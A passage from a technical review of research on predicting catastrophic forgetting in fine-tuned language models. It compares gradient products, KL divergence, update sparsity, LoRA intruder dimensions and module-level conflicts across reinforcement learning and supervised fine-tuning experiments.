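| Document's gradient times the update | −0.003 | −0.009 |
| Document's gradient times the task's gradient | 0.061 | 0.052 |

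The appendix puts a minus sign in front of the product of gradients, so a higher value predicts more forgetting. If the reported correlation of 0.061 uses that sign, it is in the expected direction. A straight-line prediction would still account for less than 0.4% of the variation.

Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain such low figures. When Jin and Ren fine-tuned OLMo-7B on eight tasks again with a different random seed, forgetting on individual documents correlated at 0.94 with the original results.

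The table also has a simple structure. A rank-1 approximation assigns one number to each task and one to each document, and multiplies them. It can represent some tasks causing more forgetting and some documents being easier to forget, but not a document that is easily forgotten only after certain tasks. Its R-squared was still above 0.5 on the OLMo models. A rank-3 approximation, which adds two more such patterns, reached more than 0.69. In a table of pure noise with 85 rows, three patterns would account for about 4% of the variation.

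This regularity is compatible with the loss expansion. Suppose all 85 updates pointed in the same direction and differed only in length. The gradient term would be the update's length times the slope of each document's loss in that direction, and the curvature term would be half the squared length times the document's curvature in that direction. Each term would form a rank-1 table, so a good low-rank fit doesn't show which term caused the forgetting.

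### Filling in the row for a new task

Matrix completion uses the structure of a table to estimate its missing entries. Recommender systems use it to guess a customer's rating of a film from that customer's other ratings and those of other customers. Here, the new task is like a new customer and the rises in loss are like ratings, as in this invented example.

| Task | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 | Document 4 |
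|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Summarising | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| New task | 0.5 | 0.3 | ? | ? |

Each known entry for the new task is the sum of the entries above it. If every task is a mix of the same two patterns, the missing entries must be 0.5 and 0.8, so document 4 is the most urgent to replay. Jin and Ren's version used five patterns and 30 measured examples for each new task.

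Those 30 measurements require a model that has already trained at least partly on the new task. The method therefore avoids testing thousands of other examples, but developers can't use it to predict forgetting before training starts. In one variant, Jin and Ren took the measurements after the first 10% of training and used the predictions to choose which examples to replay during the rest.

The predictions were tested on tasks left out of the fitting. For OLMo-7B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions, the aim was to predict which right answers would become wrong. Matrix completion had an F1 score of 58.16 out of 100, compared with 6.4 for random guessing. F1 is high only if a method finds most of the forgotten examples and raises few false alarms.

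However, random guessing is a weak comparison. A simpler additive model, which sums one number for the task and one for the old example, scored 55.81. Most of the success therefore comes from identifying examples that are easily forgotten whatever the new task. On new tasks of a different kind from those used in fitting, the additive model scored 43.57 and the five-pattern model scored 42.91.

On some models, the extra patterns did more to help predict how much the loss would rise. On new tasks of a familiar kind, they reduced the additive model's typical error by 22% on MPT-7B, another open model, but by only 4% on OLMo-7B and less than 1% on OLMo-1B.

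The predictions were still useful for choosing what to replay. In most of the setups, replaying documents with high predicted forgetting protected other old documents significantly better than replaying random ones. On OLMo-1B, choosing documents by gradient products did no better than choosing them at random. But replaying documents with high predicted forgetting barely improved benchmark scores. Fine-tuning OLMo-7B-Instruct reduced its instruction-following score from 39.93 to 21.04 without replay, and to 21.14 with these documents replayed.

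### What the near-zero correlations rule out

These results are strong evidence against using Jin and Ren's gradient estimates to choose documents, but weaker evidence against the expansion, because the estimates left out or distorted several parts of it.

Jin and Ren calculated the gradients at the original model, then compared them with forgetting after 1,000 training steps. The product of an example's gradient and the actual update leaves out curvature, which may matter over that many steps. The product of two gradients also assumes that training keeps following the new task's initial gradient.

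They also compressed the gradients and updates by random projection, which shortens a vector by multiplying it by a random matrix. The error in the dot product of two compressed vectors depends on the vectors' lengths, not on the product's size. For two vectors of length 1 compressed to 10,000 numbers, the typical error is 0.01. If the true product is 0.005, the estimate has the wrong sign about 31% of the time. The paper doesn't state how many numbers the compression kept.

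Compression error would weaken a correlation but not necessarily remove it. With a typical error of 0.01, a perfect correlation would fall to about 0.45 if the standard deviation of the true products were 0.005, and to about 0.1 if it were 0.001. Compression could therefore explain the result only if the true products varied much less than the error.

It is also unclear whether the correlations pool all the tasks. Pooling tasks, like pooling training methods, could hide a measure's ability to rank documents correctly within each task. But it would also raise the correlation for a measure that identifies damaging tasks or generally fragile documents, which account for much of the variation in the table.

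The product with the real update uses the direction in which the weights actually moved, yet it predicted forgetting no better than the product of gradients. A wrong guess about direction is therefore unlikely to explain the whole failure. Curvature and estimation error are more plausible explanations, but separating them would require measuring uncompressed products over both short and long stretches of training.

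### Interactions between single tokens

Ren and colleagues calculated the exact product of the gradients of an old and a new token, and compared it with the measured change in the old token's log-probability after one training step on the new one. The two nearly matched throughout fine-tuning. The first-order theory can therefore be accurate for one step even if a product calculated at the start poorly predicts the result of 1,000 steps.

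They also split the product into parts that are cheaper to calculate. The part that comes from the model's output layer is

change in log-probability ≈ η (e_old·e_new)(h_old·h_new)

where h is the model's final internal vector for a token's context. The vector e has an entry for each word in the vocabulary: 1 for the correct word and 0 for the others, minus the model's probabilities.

For example, suppose the vocabulary has three words and the model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in an old context where the first word is correct. Then e_old is (0.3, −0.2, −0.1). In a new context, the model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, but the training text contains the second word, so e_new is (−0.9, 0.95, −0.05). The dot product of these vectors is −0.455. The internal vectors usually have a positive dot product, so learning the new word makes the old answer less likely.

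A further term covers the earlier layers. Ren and colleagues approximate it from the similarity of the two contexts at each layer, which avoids calculating gradients. Before fine-tuning, this approximation ranked interactions by strength, ignoring sign, with a rank correlation of 0.88, but its signs were close to random. After about 100 training steps, less than 1% of the run, it had the right sign about 70% of the time, and about 90% of the time for the strongest interactions.

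A developer who used this approximation before training would know which old predictions the new data affects most, but not whether it helps or harms them. This problem doesn't explain the null result on OLMo-1B, because Jin and Ren compressed real gradients instead of approximating them from contexts. It does show that a low-compute estimate can fail where the exact product works.

Ren and colleagues come closest to a forecast in their work on prompt format. Their theory implies that performance on old prompts should degrade more when those prompts share the format of the new data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on mathematics labelled "Problem" and "Result", then tested it on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with instructions to answer with a single letter. Each question appeared once with those labels and once with "Question" and "Answer". Before training, the model broke the single-letter rule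 on 7.7% of questions with the training labels and 11.4% with the other labels. After training, these rates were 94.9% and 31.5%.

The same question could therefore be safe or damaged depending on its labels. But changing the labels barely protected Qwen2.5-1.5B, which broke the rule at least 99.5% of the time in both formats. The experiment predicts which group of prompts will be damaged more, but Ren and colleagues don't rank held-out examples by gradient product and then check the ranking after a full training run.

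### Conflict in individual questions and weights

*Collaborative Parameter Learning* reports a much stronger link between gradient products and forgotten examples. It divides each dataset into questions a model answered correctly and questions it answered wrongly, then trains the model on the wrong ones. It takes the correctly answered questions whose gradient product with the training set was negative and compares the most negative third with the third closest to zero.

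On MMLU, Qwen2.5-3B forgot 37.9% of the examples in the most negative third and none of those in the third closest to zero. The most negative third was forgotten more in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, but the difference was sometimes small. On medical questions, for example, Llama 3.2 3B forgot 12.6% of the most negative third and 11.1% of the third closest to zero.

Several differences from the OLMo experiment could explain the contrast. The old and new questions came from the same dataset, and the models were trained by plain gradient descent with very small learning rates, which is closer to what the formula assumes. Comparing extreme groups also makes a trend look clearer than correlating across all examples does.

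The size of the product, rather than its sign, separated the forgotten questions from the rest. The group sizes imply that about 840 of the 877 MMLU questions Qwen2.5-1.5B had answered correctly had negative products. A rule based on the sign would therefore have flagged nearly all 877, but the model forgot only 188.

Gradient size partly reflects how confident the model was. On a yes-or-no question, the loss gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the right answer. An answer with a probability of 0.6 can therefore have a gradient 40 times as large as one with a probability of 0.99, and it is also much closer to becoming wrong. Ranking questions by confidence alone might work as well, but the paper doesn't test this. It also doesn't say when in training the gradients were calculated, so the result describes forgetting in completed runs but doesn't establish that forgetting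 can be predicted in advance.

The same paper splits the gradient product into one contribution per weight. If the old and new gradients are (3, 1) and (−2, 1), the first weight contributes −6 and the second contributes 1. A weight is called "conflicting" if its contribution is negative. The paper summarises the share of conflicting weights as 50–75%, but the measured shares ranged from 47.1% to 76.0%. Two unrelated gradients would give about 50%, so the range for the Qwen models, 47.1% to 57.9%, isn't far from chance.

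The share of conflicting weights also doesn't reliably predict how much a model forgets. For Llama 3.2 1B, 76.0% of weights conflicted on medical questions and 57.9% on common-sense questions, but the model forgot 13.4% of the medical questions it had known and 44.1% of the common-sense ones. This may be partly because it learned far more of the new common-sense questions than of the new medical ones.

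In one experiment, researchers used about half of the questions Qwen2.5-1.5B had answered correctly to identify conflicting weights, froze those weights during training, and tested the model on the other half. On MMLU, forgetting fell from 26.0% to 10.9%. The pattern of conflict therefore carries over to held-out questions to some extent, but the experiment didn't predict which of them the model would forget.

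*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) reports that forgetting is concentrated in a much smaller set of weights, the output embeddings of tokens that rarely appear in the new text. A token's output embedding is the set of weights that produces its logit. The researchers found this by freezing different groups of weights in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. The pattern may be related to the earlier FLAN-T5 example, where the logits of "not" and "duplicates" fell after a correction whose answer contained neither word. If the pattern is general, a developer could look for old examples at risk before training by counting how often the tokens in those examples' answers appear in the new data.

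## Size of the weight change compared with change in the model's outputs

Longer training or a higher learning rate usually moves the weights further, teaches more of the new task and causes more forgetting of old ones. Update norm can therefore correlate with forgetting just because both grow with the amount of training. A harder test is to compare models trained with two different algorithms to the same new-task score. If one model forgets much more than the other, a good predictor should also differ between them.

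Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to imitate answers from an outside source. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that earn a reward. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct both ways on MMLU questions. SFT raised its MMLU accuracy by 9.4 points and RL by 8.4, but average accuracy on other tasks fell by 14.6 points after SFT and by only 0.2 after RL. In the Qwen3 runs, update norm correlated with forgetting mainly because training methods differed in both, so a difference in update norm might explain this gap.

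### One curve for several algorithms

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a measure that predicts forgetting regardless of the training algorithm. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They did dozens of runs per task with different settings. With RL, the language models improved on the new task while their scores on six general benchmarks barely changed. With SFT, they also improved but forgot substantially, most of all in mathematics. The RL runs had no penalty for moving away from the original model.

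Testing many candidate measures on language models would have taken too much computing, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a small image task called ParityMNIST. A network sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct answers for a 6. The researchers first trained the network on this task together with FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, using 500 images of each. They then trained it on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

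Because several answers are correct, two equally accurate networks can have very different outputs. Suppose the original network gives the digits 0, 4, 1 and 5 probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 for an image of an even digit. One trained network gives them 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Both put 98% of the probability on the correct answers, 0 and 4, but the KL divergence from the original network is 0.30 for the first and 1.58 for the second. SFT can produce the second kind of network if every even digit is labeled 0, as in one setup. RL rewards 0 and 4 equally, so dropping either answer would not increase the reward.

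Shenfeld and colleagues calculated KL divergence on the new task's images. This requires the original model but no old data, so it removes the main practical obstacle to using KL divergence on a language model. A developer can track the divergence during training but can't calculate it beforehand.

They trained networks with two versions of RL and three sets of SFT labels, at 15 learning rates. Counting checkpoints from partway through training, they had about 500 runs per method. They then fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting as a function of each measure.

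| Measure of change | R-squared |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original model's probabilities first (forward KL) | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, trained model's probabilities first (reverse KL) | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output probabilities | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |
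| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |

L1 adds up the absolute changes, L2 is ordinary length, and the spectral norm is the most that an update can stretch an input of length 1. The list doesn't include the plain update norm, but closely related measures predicted forgetting poorly. Some networks forgot little after large weight changes, and others forgot after small ones, as one would expect if curvature matters as well as distance. An R-squared of 0.58 leaves 42% of the variation unexplained, compared with 4% for forward KL. It is still not negligible, since a straight-line correlation of 0.76 would give the same R-squared.

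The Fisher-weighted result is more surprising because the researchers calculated the Fisher matrix on old-task inputs, so for small updates this measure should approximate the KL divergence on the old task. Many of the updates may have been too large for that approximation. Measuring outputs instead of weights is also not enough, because the L2 distance between output probabilities did better than L1 weight change but no better than the other two weight measures. Forward KL differs from this L2 distance mainly in giving great weight to answers that were plausible under the original model but have almost no probability under the trained model.

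For language models, a quadratic fit of forgetting on forward KL divergence had an R-squared of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the lower figure to noise in estimating KL divergence and accuracy. They give no matching table of other measures for language models, so the evidence that KL divergence tracks forgetting much better than weight change does comes from a three-layer network with about half a million weights. All of these figures describe fits to runs the researchers had already seen, and checkpoints from the same run are not independent.

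### Labels that keep the outputs close to the original

Shenfeld and colleagues also changed the KL divergence deliberately. For each digit image, they calculated the label probabilities that give perfect accuracy with the smallest KL divergence from the original network. The solution drops the wrong answers and keeps the original proportions among the right ones. In the example above, it labels the image 0 half the time and 4 half the time.

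SFT on these labels forgot less than RL did at the same new-task accuracy. In a second experiment, SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched that network's balance between learning and forgetting. Both results are strong evidence that RL's update rule isn't what protects old abilities in this task, because SFT did as well or better with suitable labels. They are weaker evidence that KL divergence itself causes forgetting. Labels that require less change in the outputs probably also require less change in the weights and internal features, and the experiment didn't hold those constant.

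RL learns from the model's own answers, and often from wrong answers as well as correct ones. A comparison on science questions tested these two features separately. RL that used only correct answers retained old abilities about as well as RL that used both. An offline method that learned from other models' right and wrong answers forgot about as much as SFT. The important difference therefore seems to be whether the model trains on its own answers.

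*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) finds a possible reason in a simple linear classifier. Even if every label is correct, SFT fits the labels' arbitrary choice among correct answers, which can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. RL avoids this shift if it starts with no preference among the correct answers and uses exact gradients. Sampling a limited number of prompts reintroduces some of the shift.

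Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the perfect solution closest to the original model. The proof assumes that the set of possible models has a convenient mathematical shape, which is generally not true for neural networks. It also measures closeness by reverse KL, whereas forward KL was the best predictor of forgetting. Reverse KL was nearly as good on the image task.

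At each training step on digits, they also measured the cosine between the actual weight change and the gradient of the clothing loss. A positive cosine meant that the step tended to raise that loss. Steps that changed the digit outputs more, as measured by KL divergence, tended to have higher cosines. This directly links output change on the new task to harm to the old one, but again only in the small network.

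### Language models where KL divergence does worse

Chen and colleagues tested whether KL divergence predicts forgetting in two language models, with 1 and 1.5 billion weights. They trained each model on three tasks using RL, SFT on a larger model's answers, and SFT on the model's own earlier answers (self-SFT). Across these 18 runs, forward KL had a Pearson correlation of 0.52 with the drop in performance on other tasks, so a linear fit would account for 27% of the variation in forgetting.

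| Model and task | Self-SFT: KL, points lost | SFT: KL, points lost | RL: KL, points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4, 6.9 | 61.1, 26.2 | 2.6, 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3, 34.6 | 48.4, 28.9 | 4.1, 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | 796.7, 25.3 | 1254.7, 24.2 | 70.6, −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0, 3.0 | 47.8, 6.2 | 1.5, 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0, 14.0 | 9.2, 11.9 | 0.4, 0.5 |
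| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic | 896.1, 19.5 | 846.6, 29.5 | 34.9, 0.9 |

In these results, KL divergence separates RL from SFT well but is a poor guide to which SFT run forgets less. RL had both the smallest KL divergence and the least forgetting in every row. Of the two kinds of SFT, the one with the smaller KL divergence forgot less in only two of the six rows. The rank correlation between KL divergence and forgetting is 0.36 among the 12 SFT runs, compared with 0.54 when the RL runs are included.

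KL divergence values also can't be compared across tasks. Llama had a KL divergence of 70.6 after RL on arithmetic and lost nothing, while Qwen had a divergence of 3.0 after self-SFT on MMLU and lost 14 points. Values in the hundreds suggest that the calculation summed KL divergence over whole answers, in which case longer answers would raise it.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, found that the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting could change sign with the training data. They trained models on invented news stories or biomedical documents and measured forgetting in instruction following and mathematics. For two models trained on the news stories, all four correlations were positive, from 0.22 to 0.54. For the biomedical documents, three of the four were negative, from −0.40 to −0.55.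 But each correlation used only six data points, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in size to be statistically distinguishable from zero. Forgetting was also generally milder after the biomedical training, which left less variation to predict. The results are therefore too imprecise to confirm or refute the relationship.

Adding a penalty on KL divergence during SFT also gave mixed results. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 37.2% on hard mathematics before training, 23.9% after ordinary SFT on the news stories and 36.2% with the penalty. After SFT on the biomedical documents, it scored 29.7% without the penalty and 28.2% with it. The model may have forgotten less in the first case partly because it learned less, since its score on questions about the news was 44.6% without the penalty and 37.4% with it.

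Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report the most direct contrary result in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and found that the RL model retained more of its earlier abilities than the SFT model, despite a larger KL divergence from the original model. But they define KL divergence on the old tasks, so the result doesn't test whether KL divergence on new-task data predicts forgetting. Their RL model also started from the SFT model, so it had more training in total. The paper reports only the direction of the KL difference, not the values, and only for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

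Their alternative explanation is that RL preserves more of the model's circuits, the sets of attention heads that support a behaviour. The original circuit had 297 of the model's 576 heads. RL preserved about 68% of these and SFT 52%. Random sets of heads the same size as the RL and SFT circuits would preserve about 51% and 46% respectively, so the SFT circuit overlapped with the original only slightly more than chance. The researchers identified the circuits with chemistry questions, which belong to the new task, so the overlap doesn't directly show whether the heads behind older abilities survived.

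### When output change should fail as a guide

KL divergence on new-task data does not directly measure how a model responds to other prompts. Two models can give identical outputs on every new-task prompt and completely different outputs on others. The measure can predict forgetting only if output changes on new-task prompts are correlated with changes on old-task prompts, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mechanism to explain such a correlation.

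The size of an output change can also be misleading when it is measured across both old and new behaviour. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) treats a model as a mixture of an old behaviour and a new one. If the two don't overlap, the total KL divergence is the divergence in their shares of the mixture plus a weighted sum of the divergences within each behaviour.

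Suppose a model splits its probability equally between an old behaviour and a new one. Cutting the old behaviour's share to 10% gives a KL divergence of 0.51 and removes four fifths of that behaviour. Now suppose the old half stays the same and the new half, a bell curve, shifts by six standard deviations. If the old behaviour is far from both positions of the new one, the divergence is about 9, but the model forgets nothing.

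In this model, SFT on new data alone drives the old share to zero. If the model already describes both behaviours correctly and the old share is β, the remaining SFT loss is −log(1 − β). Lowering β always reduces this loss, for example from 0.69 when β is one half to 0.11 when it is one tenth. If old examples make up 10% of the training data, the loss is lowest when the old share is 10%.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan model RL as minimising reverse KL to a target that includes the old behaviour. The pressure to distort the old behaviour then depends on how much the old and new behaviours overlap. For two normal distributions of equal width separated by δ standard deviations, the overlap is e^(−δ²/8), or 0.61 at two standard deviations and 0.011 at six. Because the target already includes the old behaviour, the proof doesn't explain why RL without a KL penalty also forgot little in the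 language-model experiments.

In simulations, Chen and colleagues found that RL's advantage depends on the starting model. When the model had only one bell curve, learning the new behaviour meant moving that curve away from the old one. For the same gain on the new behaviour, overlap with the old one fell by 0.64 with an SFT-like objective and 0.70 with an RL-like one, on a scale from 0 to 1. When a second curve was available for the new behaviour, overlap fell by 0.12 with the SFT-like objective and hardly at all with the RL-like one. Even then, the RL-like objective began to cause forgetting when the new target was far enough from the second curve's starting position.

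### Sparsity and 16-bit arithmetic

Another proposed explanation for RL's advantage is that its updates are sparse, meaning they leave most weights unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared published models with the models they were trained from. RL had left 36–92% of the weights unchanged, while SFT had left 0.6–18.8% unchanged.

Much of this sparsity comes from how computers store the weights. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps only about eight significant binary digits. The next number after 1 that it can represent is about 1.008, so adding 0.003 to a weight of 1 has no effect. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) puts the threshold for changing a weight at roughly 1/256 of its size, and most updates fall below it at the low learning rates typical of RL. When Shenfeld and colleagues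 trained with 32-bit numbers, performance was identical and the sparsity disappeared. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found, in five RL setups with a 30-billion-weight model, that the sparsity arose when the system converted 32-bit weights to 16 bits.

The effect isn't specific to RL either. The first fine-tuning runs for *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* stored weights in bfloat16, and 77–98% of the weights never changed. Any comparison of update norms has the same problem, because rounding can erase many small changes before anyone measures them.

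Zhu and colleagues agree that a higher learning rate removes most of the sparsity, but they argue that rounding only partly explains it. Five RL runs from the same model, on different data, tended to change the same weights. In one layer, the overlap between runs was 0.55–0.60, compared with 0.37–0.47 expected by chance. RL also rotated the main directions of the weight matrices less than SFT did, as measured by principal angles. Zhu and colleagues propose that RL updates avoid directions of high curvature. If the losses on earlier tasks also curve sharply in those directions, RL would forget less than SFT for updates of the same length.

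### Why full rank says little

Rank can't explain the difference between the algorithms in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, because every algorithm produced full-rank updates. A full-rank update can still be concentrated in a few directions. For example, an update with singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1 has rank 4, but its first direction accounts for 9/12 of its squared length. Stable rank measures this concentration by dividing the total squared length by the largest squared singular value, which gives 12/9, or about 1.33, in this example.

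*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* shows that how much an update differs from random noise depends on the measure used. In an SFT update of Qwen2.5-0.5B, 97% of the singular values were at least a hundredth of the largest, close to the 99.6% for noise. However, the update's stable rank was 4.5 times lower than that of noise, and its top direction held 4.2% of the squared length, compared with 0.6% for noise.

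However, the concentration of a model's updates isn't enough to tell what it learned. Training on Wikipedia text with the words in random order gave the most concentrated updates. The rank of the finished weights can be even less informative. In one test, a random update the same size as a real one barely changed the weights' effective rank but cut accuracy on school arithmetic from 60% to 5%.

### New dominant directions in LoRA

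LoRA and full fine-tuning can also differ when their new-task scores are equal. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after training. It calls a singular vector of the trained matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine with every original singular vector is below a chosen threshold. A vector spread evenly over 4,096 original directions would easily count as one, since its cosine with each is only 0.016. Among the ten singular vectors with the largest singular values in each trained matrix, LoRA often produced intruder dimensions and full fine-tuning almost never did.

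In LoRA fine-tuning, forgetting tended to increase with the number of intruders. For RoBERTa, a small language model, the rank correlation between the number of intruders and the loss on pretraining text was 0.971. For LLaMA2-7B, the correlation with forgetting was 0.59. The reported p-values imply about 15 checkpoints for RoBERTa and 30 for LLaMA2-7B. Neither model showed a significant correlation between intruders and new-task accuracy. In RoBERTa, higher learning rates produced both more intruders and more forgetting. Higher learning rates normally increase update size too, so the correlation alone doesn't show whether intruders or update size explains the forgetting.

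Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the strongest intruder dimension in each weight matrix after training. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics, reducing these directions to 30% of their strength reduced forgetting by 33.3% and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Shrinking original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that the intruder dimensions contributed to forgetting, but the control is imperfect because shrinking an original direction also removes something the model learned in pretraining. Shrinking other parts of the LoRA update by the same amount would be a fairer comparison.

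The number of intruders does not predict forgetting across algorithms. After training on a single task, full fine-tuning generally forgot more than LoRA, although it had almost no intruders. When RoBERTa learned six tasks in sequence, LoRA instead forgot earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning. Among the LoRA runs, the lowest ranks forgot most, and each task added more intruders. Counting intruders requires only the weights before and after training. A developer could use the count to choose between LoRA runs with equal new-task scores, but not to choose between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

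## Damage when whole-model gradients look unrelated

Ding and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model with four billion weights, on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. They report that the model lost much of its mathematical ability after training on question answering, although the cosine between the two tasks' gradients stayed near zero. A cosine near zero implies that a small step for the new task barely changes the old task's loss. The table gives the model's average benchmark scores.

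| Ability | Original model | After code | After mathematics | After question answering | After creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 43.19 | 59.63 | 66.49 | 59.90 | 57.66 |
| Code | 29.57 | 52.67 | 50.69 | 50.99 | 50.47 |
| Question answering | 60.64 | 60.89 | 60.52 | 62.34 | 62.34 |
| Creative writing | 82.44 | 82.40 | 81.44 | 81.79 | 86.52 |

Mathematics lost 8.8 points after its own stage, 6.6 of them during question answering. Code lost only 2.2 points over three later stages.

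### The cosine came from a different run

Ding and colleagues measured the cosine during joint training, where every batch mixed all four domains. The jointly trained model scored 64.80 in mathematics, close to the 66.84 of a model trained on mathematics alone, so the near-zero cosine comes from a run with little damage. They didn't measure the cosine in the sequential run, so the relationship between the two gradients at the start of the question-answering stage is unknown.

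The effect of training on question answering depended heavily on the starting weights. When the researchers trained the original model on question answering alone, its mathematics score rose from 43.19 to 55.31. When they did so after the mathematics stage, the score fell from 66.49 to 59.90. A cosine measured at one set of weights couldn't have predicted both results. A likely reason, based on the loss expansion, is that a model that is still poor at mathematics can have a large mathematics gradient, so a step for another task may also lower the mathematics loss. That gradient shrinks as the model approaches its best mathematics score.

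The order of training also mattered. When question answering came first and mathematics second, the question-answering score fell only from 63.31 to 63.00. The cosine between the two tasks' gradients at a given set of weights doesn't depend on which task comes first, so it could explain this asymmetry only if it were measured separately at each starting point.

Each of these results comes from a single run, so differences of less than a point mean little. This weakens the replication on a second model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, whose mathematics score fell by only 0.58 points after training on question answering.

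### Cancellation between modules

The dot product of two whole-model gradients is the sum of the dot products for the model's modules, such as its attention and feed-forward blocks. Ding and colleagues found that the cosines between mathematics and question-answering gradients were consistently negative in some modules and consistently positive in others, so the modules' contributions partly cancelled in the total. However, even the module cosines were small, and the researchers highlighted the most extreme ones. Some modules would stand out by chance, although chance alone would be less likely to produce the same sign throughout training.

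*Collaborative Parameter Learning* shows that individual weights' contributions to the gradient product can largely cancel. For Qwen2.5-3B on school science questions, the positive contributions added up to 2,237 and the negative ones to −2,569, leaving a total of −332. Cancellation was proportionally weaker for Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU, where the sums were 2,116 and −64,263.

But cancellation can't explain damage by itself. For a small, plain gradient step, the change in the old loss depends only on the total dot product of the old and new gradients, so if helpful and harmful modules cancel in that total, their effects on the old loss cancel too. Damage also requires something that makes those effects unequal, such as curvature or an optimizer that takes larger steps in some modules than in others. In the Qwen example, doubling the step for the weights with negative contributions would make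 the net harmful total almost nine times as large.

### Neurons that both tasks use

Ding and colleagues next compared which neurons had changed in four models, each trained from the original model on one domain. A neuron here is one channel of a feed-forward block, with its incoming and outgoing weights. In each layer, they took the 10% of neurons that had changed most for each domain and calculated the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either.

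The average overlap was below 0.19 for every pair of domains, which the paper describes as weak. But by the formula Zhu and colleagues use for random sets, two random selections of 10% of the neurons would have an overlap of only 0.053. At 0.19, two sets share about 32% of their members, compared with 10% by chance. The domains changed mostly different neurons, but could still share many more than unrelated updates would.

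The overlap was higher for the neurons that were most active while the model worked on each domain. Mathematics and question answering had an overlap of 0.515, so about 68% of their most active neurons were the same. Creative writing's overlap with the other domains was between 0.263 and 0.296. This fits the greater damage from question answering. But as in the linear models, shared features can help as well as harm, so the researchers also compared the direction of the changes.

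In the neurons that both domains had changed most, the updates for code and mathematics pointed in similar directions at every depth, and code training had improved mathematics. For mathematics and question answering, the average cosine was negative in layers 3 to 6 and positive in layers 14 to 21. The question-answering update in this comparison came from the run that raised the mathematics score by 12 points, so training can bring a large overall benefit even when the updates oppose each other in a few layers.

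About 97% of the neurons that changed heavily in training on both domains were also among the most active for both. This is partly expected, because the gradient on a neuron's outgoing weights is proportional to its activity. The result suggests that a developer could measure shared activity before the new training to see which neurons both domains are likely to change heavily, though not whether those changes will conflict.

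### Undoing part of the update

In a more direct test, Ding and colleagues reversed part of the question-answering update to see whether mathematics performance recovered. They scored each neuron by its activity on both tasks, how much it changed during the question-answering stage, and how strongly its mathematics and question-answering updates opposed each other. They then reset the highest-scoring neurons to their values from before that stage, without further training. A larger version of the test also reset parts of the attention blocks, chosen by the size and opposition of their updates.

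| Units restored | Share of units | Mathematics score | Mathematics loss recovered | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 59.90 | 0% | 0 |
| Random neurons | 1.3% | 59.49 | −6.3% | +0.01 |
| Selected neurons | 1.3% | 61.25 | 20.4% | −0.06 |
| Selected neurons and attention units | 9.8% | 63.68 | 57.4% | −0.13 |
| Everything | 100% | 66.49 | 100% | −1.81 |

Restoring 9.8% of the units recovered more than half of the lost mathematics score and lost only about 7% of the gain in question answering. This is good evidence that much of the damage was separable from what the model had learned in that stage. The paper doesn't report the effect of restoring a random 9.8% of units for comparison. If damage grew with the square of the update's length, shrinking the whole update by 9.8% would remove roughly 19% of it.

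The experiment is less informative about why those units mattered, because the differences between selection methods are too small to show that opposing updates caused the damage. Choosing neurons by shared activity alone also recovered 20.4% when the number restored in each layer stayed the same, and 16.6% when activity determined those numbers too. The full method gained only 1.35 points at the 1.3% level, and restoring random neurons changed the score by 0.41 points.

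Ding and colleagues also measured the curvature of the mathematics objective along the part of the update they had reversed, and along two random selections of the same number of units from that update. One selection had the same number of units in each layer as the reversed part, while the other matched it only in total. At the end of the mathematics stage, curvature along the reversed part was 4.5 times that along the layer-matched selection and 7.4 times that along the other. With a smaller measuring step, the ratios were 4.0 and 5.1.

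These ratios fell to 1.3 and 2.2 after 150 steps of question answering. At the checkpoint selected for the end of that stage, the curvature was negative along the chosen part and positive along both random ones. In the exact loss expansion, damage depends on the average curvature over the whole path, and the researchers didn't measure that average. High curvature at the start makes the chosen part a plausible source of damage but doesn't establish how much it caused.

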